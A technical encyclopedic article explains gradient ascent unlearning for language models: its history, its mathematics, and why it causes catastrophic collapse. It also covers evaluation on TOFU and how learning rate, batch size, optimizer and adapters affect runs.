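# Gradient ascent unlearning and its catastrophic collapse

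## What gradient ascent unlearning is and where it came from

Gradient ascent (GA) unlearning is a procedure for making a trained language model forget chosen text. It reverses the ordinary training step, changing the model's weights so that it predicts the text worse instead of better. It takes little compute and needs only the model and the unwanted text. But if a run lasts too long or takes steps that are too large, the model produces gibberish on every prompt, a failure researchers call catastrophic collapse. GA is still used as a baseline and as a starting point for other methods. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, describes it as "the fundamental strategy to unlearn".

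### Prediction loss and memorization

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really followed, and adjusts the weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix the model's behaviour) so that this token becomes more probable. The measure of error is the prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the loss is

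$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. Some authors divide the sum by the number of tokens to get an average. A correct token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, again and again, and for this reason the usual procedure has the name gradient descent.

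Much of what a language model learns to lower its loss is general, such as grammar, facts that recur in many documents, and common patterns of argument. But it can also lower its loss on a particular passage by memorizing that passage word for word. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) note in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* that attackers had already extracted names, phone numbers, email addresses, licensed code and private clinical notes from trained models. Extraction is easier from larger models and from models trained on data with duplicate passages left in.

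### Why remove text, and why not retrain

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have a business erase their personal data. Deleting a record from a company's files leaves its traces in any model trained on it. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) argued that a business that only deletes the record may not have complied, because attacks on the model can still reveal the data. In 2021, the chatbot Iruda led to a lawsuit after it gave out the home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. A second motive is copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, and *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, cites the case among the reasons for unlearning research. A third motive is to remove dangerous knowledge.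 *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biology assistant that helps someone overcome the obstacles to making a biological weapon.

In each case the sure remedy is to train a new model on everything except the unwanted text. For a large language model this is prohibitively expensive, and a developer would have to do it again for every new request. *FAME* (2025), a multilingual benchmark about fictional actors, cites an estimate that unlearning can take over 100,000 times less computation than retraining. Most researchers therefore work on approximate methods, which make small changes to the existing model.

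The forget set is the text, or the question-answer pairs, that the model should forget. The retain set is text whose knowledge the model should keep. Formally, it is all the remaining training data, but in practice experimenters usually use a sample of it for further training, testing or both. The retrained model is the one that training without the forget set would have produced. Ideally, an unlearned model would match it, but for large models the retrained model is mostly hypothetical.

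Gradient ascent unlearning raises the model's prediction loss on the forget set, which the original training lowered, and leaves the rest of the training data alone. If this approximately undoes the forget set's contribution to training, the model should end up near the retrained model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that ascent does not truly reverse training, because the final weights depend on the whole path that training took.

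### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers used gradient ascent on image classifiers before trying it on language models. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tested it as "Negative Gradient" in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, where it was one of four simple baselines for their own method, which adds noise to the weights. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and on celebrity faces, then tried to remove the influence of either a whole class or a hundred images from one class.

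After gradient ascent on a whole class, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified every image of that class and none of the retained training images, matching a network retrained without the class. After ascent on the hundred images, the network still classified all of them correctly, while a network retrained without them got 19.3 percent wrong. Golatkar and colleagues then trained the networks that had undergone ascent on the forgotten images once more and measured how long they took to recover. The networks recovered quickly, so the team concluded that ascent had removed very little information from the weights, even where the error rates matched those of retraining.

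Graves and colleagues reversed training more literally. In their "amnesiac unlearning", a model's owner logs the weight change from each batch of training examples and, when asked to delete data, subtracts the changes from the batches that contained it. Unlike GA as later authors use the term, this method computes no new gradients and depends on a log that takes a lot of storage. It shares a flaw with GA, which Graves and colleagues themselves described. If a network learns from three batches and its owner then subtracts the change from the second, the result differs from a network trained on only the first and third, because the third change was computed from weights that the second had already moved.

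How much of a data point's influence can anyone reverse cheaply? Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, answered by writing out the whole sequence of training steps as an approximation around the starting weights $w_0$:

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \nabla L(w_0, x_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i).$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each step), and $\nabla L(w_0, x_i)$ is the gradient on batch $x_i$, taken at the starting weights. Anyone with the starting weights can compute an unwanted example's gradient in the first sum and add it back to remove its contribution. The terms $f(i)$ hold the effects of earlier steps on later ones, and an unwanted example's influence is spread throughout them. Finding and removing its share there would take about as much computation as training on one example at a time. Thudi and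 colleagues therefore only estimated the size of the second sum. Their estimate grows with the number of steps, the curvature of the loss and the distance the weights have moved.

Reversing training with little compute therefore works best when training was short and changed the weights little, but pretraining a large language model is long and changes them a lot. GA on language models also differs from the method of Thudi and colleagues in that it computes gradients at the final weights, since the starting weights are often unavailable or irrelevant, and takes many steps instead of one.

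Jang and colleagues brought gradient ascent to language models by negating the training objective. They noted that an image classifier chooses among tens of classes, while a language model chooses among about 50,000 tokens at every position in a sequence. They tested models of up to 2.7 billion weights and reported that the larger ones forgot the target passages with little or no loss of general ability. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, extended the method to harmful answers, copyrighted text and factual errors. They knew the method was considered coarse but argued that a large model has enough capacity to tolerate it. In their own runs, however, plain ascent left models producing nonsense on both harmful and ordinary prompts.

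### Two aims under one name

Jang and colleagues were motivated by people who ask for their data to be deleted. The standard that fits such a request is a model retrained without that data, so the unlearned model should behave as if it had never been trained on it. Yao and colleagues explicitly rejected that standard. They aimed only to stop a model from producing unwanted outputs, and they counted blank space or an unrelated string as success. Their forget set did not have to come from the training data, because a harmful prompt and answer could represent harmfulness in general.

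The same run can succeed under one aim and fail under the other. Suppose that, after ascent, a model answers every question about a certain private person with a blank line. This meets the aim of keeping the model from revealing the information, but not the aim of matching a model that never encountered the person. Such a model would produce a fluent guess, and an observer could tell from the blank lines that something had been removed. Golatkar and colleagues made the same point with images. Their retrained CIFAR-10 network still recognised about four in five of the hundred pictures it had never seen, so a method that drives the error on those pictures to 100 percent has forgotten too much. They called this a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

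A weakness of the second aim is that a model may keep the knowledge in its weights even though it no longer outputs it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls the two aims removal and suppression, and argues that treating them as interchangeable leads people to misjudge what unlearning can do for legal compliance. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep the word "unlearning" for the first aim only and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They object that low scores on the forget text reward a model for not disclosing something on the surface, when nobody has compared it with a retrained model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) shows that the vocabulary was still in dispute that spring. Many papers on GA do not state their aim, and readers often have to infer it from the test used.

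### TOFU

A test of the first aim needs a retrained model for comparison. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) found a practical way to get one. They had the language model GPT-4 write biographical profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each as 20 question-answer pairs, and fixed details such as birthplace, birth year and genre in advance to keep the profiles varied. No existing model could have been trained on facts about these people, so the experimenter controls everything a model learns about them.

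A pretrained model, Llama-2-7B or Phi-1.5 in the original experiments, first trains on all 4,000 pairs for five epochs (passes through the data). The unlearning method must then erase 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors, which is 2, 10 or 20 people and 40, 200 or 400 pairs. A second copy of the pretrained model trains only on the remaining authors. This reference model stands in for one retrained from scratch, although only the last, short stage of its training differs. TOFU's task is probably easier for gradient ascent than removing something learned during pretraining, where there are far more training steps and the unwanted facts may be scattered over many documents.

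TOFU gives two scores. Model utility covers what the model should still know. It draws on questions about the retained invented authors, about real authors and about general world facts, and on each of these sets it measures three things: the probability of the correct answer, the overlap of the model's own answer with the correct one (a score known as ROUGE), and a quantity based on the truth ratio. For a question $q$ the truth ratio is

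$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the sum runs over five false answers $\hat a$ in similar wording, and the exponents correct for length in tokens. A small $R$ means that the model favours the truth. The paraphrase matters because training inflates the probability of the exact wording it used.

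Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, from three measures on each of three sets. A single very low value makes the harmonic mean low, so a model that has lost one ability altogether scores poorly even if it keeps the others. With eight values at 0.9 and one at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the reference model on the forget set. The experimenter computes the truth ratio for every question in the set with each model, then compares the two collections of values with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and returns a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. The p-value is the forget quality, and a method counts as successful if it is above 0.05. A Llama-2-7B model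 that had trained on all the authors and unlearned nothing scored about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ against the reference model on the 10 percent forget set. A pass means only that the test found no difference in this one statistic, so the models may still behave differently in other ways. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried, including GA, unlearned effectively by these two scores together.

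### Collapse and its namesakes

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues introduced the term catastrophic collapse to describe what happened when they ran GA on TOFU. Model utility quickly fell to zero, and forget quality rose briefly before it fell too. Two older or related terms sound almost the same.

Catastrophic forgetting is a term from research on continual learning, in which one network learns several tasks in turn. When the network trains on a second task, it rapidly loses accuracy on the first. Each training step lowers the loss on the new task, and the old skill disappears as a by-product. This process works poorly for deliberate forgetting. When Golatkar and colleagues continued training their CIFAR-10 network without the unwanted class, it still classified 90 percent of that class correctly. In catastrophic collapse, the model learns no new task and also loses abilities unrelated to the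 forget set. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) uses "catastrophic forgetting" more broadly, for any loss of other knowledge during unlearning, and in that sense collapse is its extreme case.

The term "model collapse", without "catastrophic", describes what happens when a generative model trains on text that earlier models produced and its output feeds the next generation. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), performance worsens with each cycle until the model is useless. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts at least eight definitions of the term in the literature. Like GA, this process can leave a model producing repetitive text, but GA involves no synthetic data and can wreck a model in a single run. One unlearning method does use model collapse. *LLM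 Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper on models that invent the names of software packages, describes Partial Model Collapse, which deliberately triggers the synthetic-data process in a targeted way to make a model forget.

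## The update, and why it never settles

### The loss and the update

The quantity that gradient ascent raises is the average prediction loss over the forget set $D_F$,

$$\mathcal{L}_F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_F}\,[\mathcal{L}(\theta, x)],$$

and each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_F(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Ordinary training has a minus sign where this update has a plus. In outline, the whole procedure is:

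```
weights = weights of the trained model
repeat N times:
    batch   = a few passages from the forget set
    loss    = average over tokens of -log p(correct token | tokens before it)
    grad    = gradient of loss with respect to weights
    weights = weights + learning_rate * grad
```

Optimizers in standard training software minimize the loss by default, so a programmer can implement gradient ascent by flipping the sign of the loss. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the GA loss as the ordinary prediction loss and maximizes it, while Zhang and colleagues define it as the negative of that loss, which is the log-probability of the forget text, and minimize it. Both methods produce the same weights. Flipping the sign of both the loss and the update restores ordinary training, which teaches the model the text more firmly. The mistake shows within a few steps, because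 the prediction loss on the forget set falls when it should rise.

The loop contains no retain set, and it has no stopping condition except the number $N$.

### The push on one token

At each position in a passage the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, $z_v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If $y$ is the correct token, the loss at that position is

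$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = -(1 - p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v.$$

A step of gradient ascent therefore pushes the correct token's logit down with strength $1 - p_y$ and pushes every other logit up in proportion to that token's probability. The upward pushes also add up to $1 - p_y$, so they balance the downward push.

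The push is 0.01 for a well-memorized token with $p_y = 0.99$, 0.5 at $p_y = 0.5$, and 0.999 at $p_y = 0.001$. Ordinary training applies the same push in the opposite direction, so it slows down as the probability approaches one and the push disappears. Ascent moves the probability away from one, so it starts slowly on memorized text, speeds up as the model forgets, and then continues at a nearly constant pace however improbable the correct token becomes.

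The prediction loss is convex as a function of the logits, like a valley that may have a flat floor but has no summit, so gradient ascent has no peak at which to stop. Memorized text lies close to the floor, which is why the first steps are small. This argument does not settle the matter for a real transformer, because its loss is not convex in its weights. However, *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about plain gradient ascent. It describes the objective as having no stationary point, meaning no setting of the weights at which the update would be zero, and leaves the method out of its comparison of fourteen unlearning methods because it does not converge.

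### An unlimited loss with a limited gradient

The prediction loss has no upper limit, since $-\log p$ grows without end as $p$ approaches zero. The gradient on the logits is bounded, however, and its component for the correct token never exceeds one in magnitude. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026), which proposes a bounded alternative, says that gradient ascent "produces arbitrarily large gradients", but this is not true of the gradient on the logits.

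The confusion probably comes from the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability, $-1/p$, which grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero. At a probability of one in a million, its size is a million. But a step changes the logit, and the probability changes with the logit at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is about one in a million at that point. Multiplying the two gives a gradient of size $1 - p$. Including the entries for all the other tokens, the logit gradient at one position has a length of at most $\sqrt{2}$.

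The gradient on the weights is the logit gradient multiplied by the sensitivity of the logits to the weights. Yin and colleagues therefore bound the weight gradient by $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of that sensitivity. Nothing keeps the sensitivity small once a run has damaged the network, so the weight gradient may become very large in practice. That growth would come from the state of the network, not from the loss being unbounded.

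The main problem with GA is that its gradient does not vanish, even after a token is forgotten. The loss then behaves like a straight line with a constant upward slope and no upper limit, so GA keeps taking moderate-sized steps and never settles.

Some later methods weaken the update as a token's probability falls. Yin and colleagues argue that these methods stop too early and leave the forgotten text easy to recover with a little further training. They want an update that persists after a token has become improbable, as GA's does, but they object that nothing ties GA's update to a target.

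### A two-token example

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, one correct and one wrong, and its only parameter is the margin $m$ by which the correct token's score exceeds the wrong one's. The probability of the correct token is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. With a learning rate of one, each step of gradient ascent lowers $m$ by $1 - p$, and a descent step would raise it by the same amount.

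Treating the steps as a continuous flow gives a formula for the whole run. Since $1 - p = 1/(1 + e^m)$, the margin changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (1 + e^m)\,dm = -dt,$$

and the quantity $m + e^m$ falls by exactly one per step. At $p = 0.9$ the margin is $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ and $m + e^m \approx 11.20$. After ten steps the sum is 1.20, which corresponds to $m \approx 0.10$. For descent the sum rises by one per step. The table follows both procedures from the same start.

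| Step | Ascent: $p$ | Ascent: push $1-p$ | Ascent: loss | Descent: $p$ | Descent: push $1-p$ | Descent: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.177 | 0.194 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.646 | 0.948 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| 15 | 0.021 | 0.979 | 3.85 | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.00015 | 1.000 | 8.80 | 0.965 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
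| 40 | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ | 1.000 | 28.8 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

If we compute the forty steps one by one instead of using the continuous approximation, ascent runs about one step behind these figures. The probability is then 0.60 after ten steps, and the loss is 7.7 after twenty and 27.7 after forty.

Each step of descent lowers the loss by less than the one before. Forty steps raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.98, and the loss can never fall below zero. Ascent takes about ten steps to bring the model to even odds. With two choices, a model with no information about the answer would give even odds, so this is a reasonable place to stop if the aim is a model that was never trained on the text. Ten steps later, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 6,700. To avoid the correct token this reliably, the model must encode the right answer in some form, so it is far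 from having no information. From there on, every step adds one to the loss.

In this toy model, ascent reverses training. Descent takes about 92 steps to raise $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99, and ascent takes the same number to lower it back to 0.9. But the update doesn't depend on where training started, so if $p$ started at 0.9, ascent keeps lowering it past that value.

The timing depends heavily on the starting probability. The model reaches even odds after about 10 steps from $p = 0.9$, about 103 from 0.99, and about 1,005 from 0.999. Ten steps later, the loss is about 9 in all three cases. With plain gradient ascent, a firmly memorized passage can therefore look unaffected for most of a run and then disappear within a few steps.

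### How fast the weights move away

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this result for models with many weights and many examples. Their setting is binary logistic regression, a model that multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight vector $\theta$ and converts the resulting score into the probability that the input's label is one. The forget set has $n$ labelled inputs. The theorem, number 2 in their paper, assumes that:

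- the program takes plain gradient steps with a fixed learning rate $\eta$;
- the number of forget examples is no larger than the number of weights, and no example is a combination of the others;
- the lengths of the inputs and of the starting weight vector lie within fixed limits;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with an inner product between any two of at most a constant divided by $n$.

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the forget inputs, $\theta_0$ the starting weights and $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ steps. Under gradient ascent,

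$$C_1 \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; \lVert X(\theta_t - \theta_0) \rVert \;\le\; C_2 \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the constants depend only on the limits for the lengths. The distance from the start grows linearly with the number of steps. For negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant of GA whose push fades as an example is forgotten, the distance grows only like $\sqrt{n}\,\log(1 + c\,\eta t / n)$, provided that $\eta$ is at most one. With all constants set to one, going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the first distance by a hundred and merely doubles the second, from 4.6 to 9.2.

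The vector $X(\theta_t - \theta_0)$ contains the change in the model's score on each forget example, so the theorem measures distance by how much those scores have changed.

The proof follows the logic of the two-token example. Each forget example pushes the weights along its own input vector by an amount proportional to $1 - p$. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the other examples together can change the effect of this push on the example's own score by at most half. Every example's score therefore moves the wrong way at the first step, which increases $1 - p$ and makes the second push at least as strong as the first. Repeating the argument at each step shows that $1 - p$ stays between a fixed positive number and one, so the total of $t$ pushes grows linearly with $t$.

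Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable, because unlearning is meant to undo an optimization. They attribute the collapse to how fast the model diverges.

They also ran a small experiment in which the theorem's assumptions do not hold. The model had 128 weights, fewer than the 200 forget examples, and there were 1,000 retain examples. For 2,000 steps they measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models, separately on each set. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. On the forget examples, GA came within 0.005 of the retrained model in the first 1,200 steps. On the retain examples, its divergence kept growing, even with an extra loss term that trained the model on the retain set. With the same term, NPO's divergence on the retain examples rose slowly and then levelled off. These results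 show GA under favourable conditions, because it was so sensitive to the learning rate that they chose one that kept it stable for all 2,000 steps.

The theorem is only a suggestive analogy for transformers. In logistic regression an input affects the score in a fixed way, whereas in a transformer the effect of a weight change depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. Real passages are also far from orthogonal. In TOFU, for example, the invented authors have birthplaces, genres and parents, and the questions about them follow similar patterns. The constants depend on the data, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate the step at which a given model will fail.

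The theorem also covers only the forget set. It shows that scores on forget examples diverge, but not what happens to the model's behavior on other inputs. In logistic regression, an input orthogonal to every forget example keeps exactly the same score, however long the run. Linear divergence on the forget set could therefore, in principle, leave the rest of the model unharmed, so the collapse of general abilities needs a further explanation.

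### How the damage spreads

A transformer processes every prompt with the same weight matrices rather than keeping separate weights for each document, so a change that lowers the probability of one passage also alters the scores on others. To a first approximation, the change in another prompt's score is the inner product of the weight change and the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. It is zero only if the two vectors are orthogonal.

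The two-token example shows this effect if we add an innocent prompt that also starts at $p = 0.9$ and whose score overlaps with the forget prompt's by 10 percent, so that its margin falls a tenth as much at each step. After 10 steps the forget prompt is at 0.52 and the innocent one is still at 0.88. The innocent prompt falls to 0.75 after 20 steps and 0.29 after 40, when the model usually gets it wrong. Almost all of this harm comes after the forget prompt has reached even odds. If the updates had shrunk to zero, the innocent prompt would have kept most of its probability.

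Forgotten and retained knowledge probably overlap in practice. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues assume that the two share entangled representations, so that each forgetting step disturbs what the model should keep. Yin and colleagues measured a cruder kind of overlap, in the text itself. In the version of TOFU that removes 10 percent of the authors, about 44 percent of the distinct pairs of neighbouring words in the forget set also occur in the retain set.

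Much of any forget passage is ordinary language. In the sentence "She was born in Lisbon", only the last word is a fact about the person, but GA pushes down the probability of every token, including "was", "born" and "in". Even a model trained without the forget set is confident about such easy continuations, as Yin and colleagues point out. A model that assigns "in" a low probability after "born" has lost some general English as well as the biography. At first these easy tokens have probabilities close to one, so their gradients are almost zero. As the shared weights change, the tokens' probabilities fall and their gradients grow.

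The objective also doesn't specify how the loss should rise. A token's probability is its share of a total, so, as Gu and colleagues note, the model can raise the loss either by lowering the correct token's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. Each wrong token's logit rises in proportion to that token's probability, so whichever wrong token is ahead pulls further ahead. Suppose the correct token has become negligible and two wrong tokens remain, with odds of 1.5 to 1 between them. If the program adjusts the logits directly with a learning rate of one, the same kind of continuous approximation gives odds of about 3,700 to 1 after ten more steps. Ascent therefore leaves the model nearly certain of a wrong token.

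Because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, this can become a failure on all of them. One way to raise the loss at every position of the forget set at once is to raise the score of a token that is correct at none of them, whatever the context. This also raises the token's score on unrelated prompts. The outputs of damaged models fit this account but do not prove it. Gu and colleagues examined the first token that several unlearned models predicted on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. Models unlearned with methods of the gradient ascent family put very high logits on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, while the original model's logits were lower and more evenly spread.

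In one run by Yin and colleagues, gradient ascent drove the loss on text outside the forget set (the retain set) into the hundreds within roughly ten steps. If that figure is an average per token, as is usual, the model did much worse than uniform guessing among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 11.8. The run used a small model of about a billion weights that had already been through another unlearning method, and it processed a single passage per step, so the speed may not carry over to other set-ups.

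### What Adam does to the pace

The derivations so far assume plain gradient steps, whose size is proportional to the gradient. Language-model training almost always uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the gradient separately for every weight. For weight $w_i$, Adam maintains a running average $\hat{m}_i$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat{v}_i$ of its square. Applied to ascent, the update is

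$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\, \frac{\hat{m}_i}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_i} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient on a weight stays the same from step to step, the fraction is plus or minus one, and the weight moves by $\eta$ whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the average in the numerator shrinks and the weight moves less.

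The first consequence for GA is that the small gradients of memorized text, which delay plain ascent, give little protection under Adam. With plain steps, a token at $p = 0.99$ starts with a tenth of the gradient of a token at 0.9 and takes about ten times as many steps to reach even odds. Adam's normalization removes this difference. If every step lowered the margin by the same amount, the number of steps would be proportional to the starting margin, which is 4.6 for $p = 0.99$ and 2.2 for $p = 0.9$, so the better memorized token would last only about twice as long. Once the text is gone, the gradient is steady, so Adam's steps are steady too and the linear pace remains.

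Adam's update also stays practically the same when the loss is multiplied by a tenth, because its numerator and denominator shrink together. Zhang and colleagues rely on this property when they combine a forgetting term with a retain term. They note that AdamW is scale-invariant and that changing the weights of the terms does not alter the effective learning rate. Someone who wants GA to run more gently under Adam must therefore lower the learning rate instead of scaling down the loss.

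Adam's rescaling also spreads the changes more widely across the network. Plain gradient steps barely move a weight that hardly affects the forget text, whereas Adam moves a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient as far as one with a large gradient. Each step therefore also changes parts of the network that matter mainly for other text, which probably adds to the damage outside the forget set.

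Adam complicates the comparison with NPO too. The logarithmic pace in the theorem depends on gradients that fade, but Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, which could scale fading gradients back up. In short runs this happens only in part. With the usual settings, Adam's average of squared gradients reaches back about a thousand steps, while forgetting 10 percent of TOFU took Zhang and colleagues about 125 steps (400 question-answer pairs in batches of 32 over ten epochs). The large early gradients are therefore still in the denominator, and the later steps do shrink. In a run of many thousands of steps, this effect would be weaker.

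AdamW's weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, but at the settings Zhang and colleagues used it is far too weak to stop the ascent. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a decay of 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by at most one part in ten million, which adds up to about a thousandth of one percent over 125 steps.

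## Choosing the learning rate, the batch and the amount of text

Before a run, the experimenter chooses which tokens enter the loss, how many passages go into each step, how large the steps are and how much text the model should forget at once. Jang and colleagues tested several of these settings in 2022, on models that are small by present standards. Later studies, some of which left models badly damaged, help show how widely those results apply.

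The experiments used three GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile (an 825-gigabyte text collection), with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. The forget sets came from a public challenge on extracting training data, which provides 15,000 200-token passages from the Pile that a model reproduces fairly easily. For each forget-set size, the researchers drew five random samples and ran gradient ascent on each, stopping when the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen.

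Damage was measured by a model's average accuracy on nine tests of language, common sense and science. The largest model scored 52.3 percent before unlearning. Random guessing would average about 31 percent, because most of the tests are multiple-choice with two to five options. A fall from 52 to 35 percent therefore means that a model has lost most of the ability these tests measure.

### Which tokens count

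In a question-answer pair, only the answer holds what the model should forget. Yao and colleagues found ascent "much more effective" when they computed the loss on the answer tokens alone and used the question only as context. They did not report how large the difference was.

Their finding fits how the update works. If the loss includes the question, ascent also lowers the probability of its wording, although the model needs those phrases for other questions. This does little for forgetting, because a user supplies the question and the model only has to produce the answer. In standard training software, a programmer can exclude the question by giving its tokens a special label that the loss function ignores.

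The same reasoning applies to the formatting tokens of a chat model. The marker that ends the assistant's turn occurs in every answer, so ascent on it makes the model less likely to end its answers, whatever the topic. Leaving these markers out of the loss is safer.

A passage from a book or web page has no question to separate from an answer. Jang and colleagues computed the loss on all 200 tokens. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) splits each book into 200-token chunks and treats the first 100 tokens as the question and the next 100 as the answer. Its formula computes the loss only on the answer, so the loss does not directly target half of each book. The paper also tests only the second half of each chunk, so its results cannot show whether the model still knows the rest.

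### Batch size

Jang and colleagues put the whole forget set into every batch, so one epoch was a single step and their runs were short. With 32 passages at once, the 1.3-billion-weight model reached the stopping point after 13 to 15 steps. They reported that smaller batches damaged general ability, but gave no figures.

Small batches mean more steps, which is probably part of the explanation. One epoch over 32 passages takes 16 steps with a batch size of two but only one with a full batch, and under the Adam optimizer each of the 16 steps moves the weights about as far as the full-batch step would. A small batch also gives a less reliable direction, since the gradient of one passage reflects features particular to that passage as well as those it shares with the rest of the forget set. Yin and colleagues used one passage per step in the run that broke down within about ten steps.

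If the whole set does not fit in memory, the program can process it in small pieces, add up their gradients and update the weights once at the end. This technique, called gradient accumulation, gives the same step as one large batch.

### Optimizer, dropout and weight decay

The usual optimizers are Adam and AdamW, and with either one the learning rate almost alone determines how fast the weights change. On the first step, each weight's update is the learning rate times the sign of its gradient.

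Many training recipes begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. In a run of 14 steps, a warm-up would take up much of the run and make it hard to tell which rate damaged the model. Jang and colleagues kept the rate constant.

They also set dropout and weight decay to zero. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. Here it would add noise to the gradient, which would be computed on a partial network instead of the full one that users will query. Weight decay makes almost no difference in runs this short.

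### The learning rate

To choose a rate, Jang and colleagues gave the 1.3-billion-weight model 32 passages to forget in ten epochs and repeated the run three times at each of several rates. High rates made the model forget quickly but badly damaged its general performance. Low rates preserved performance, but the model did not reach the forgetting target within ten epochs. They settled on $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and used it for all three model sizes.

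The sweep ran for only ten steps, which is too few to judge the low rates. Even at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the same model needed 13 to 15 steps in the main experiments. Given more steps, a lower rate might have reached the target with less damage, so the sweep does not show which rate is best at an equal degree of forgetting.

There are also reasons to use a lower learning rate on larger models. At the same rate, the three models, from smallest to largest, took an average of about 17, 14 and 11 steps to forget 32 passages. When a run has fewer steps, each one matters more and it is harder to stop at the right moment.

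A learning rate means little without a step count. Under Adam, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is about the farthest that a weight can travel, so we can use this product to compare settings across studies. If Jang and colleagues used Adam, their 14 steps allow a distance of about $7 \times 10^{-4}$ per weight. The TOFU runs of Zhang and colleagues, at $10^{-5}$ for 125 steps, allow $1.25 \times 10^{-3}$, nearly twice as far at one fifth of the learning rate. The comparison is crude because the models and texts also differ.

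Yao and colleagues trained all the weights of OPT-1.3B at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for 1,000 batches of two examples, so the learning rate times the number of steps was $2 \times 10^{-2}$. These settings are a poor guide for plain ascent because the runs included a second loss term that kept the model's outputs on ordinary text close to the original model's. In the experiments on harmful answers, this term was weighted two to twenty times as heavily as the ascent term.

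### Full training or adapters

Many practitioners save memory by training large models with low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights, adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix $W$, and trains only $A$ and $B$. At rank 8, this leaves 65,536 parameters to train for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, instead of 16.8 million.

Learning rates for adapters and for full training are not comparable, because an adapter changes $W$ through the product of two newly initialized matrices. Yao and colleagues used $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for adapters on Llama 2 7B and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for full training of OPT-2.7B. Since both the model and the training method differ, the hundredfold gap is not evidence that adapters tolerate ascent better.

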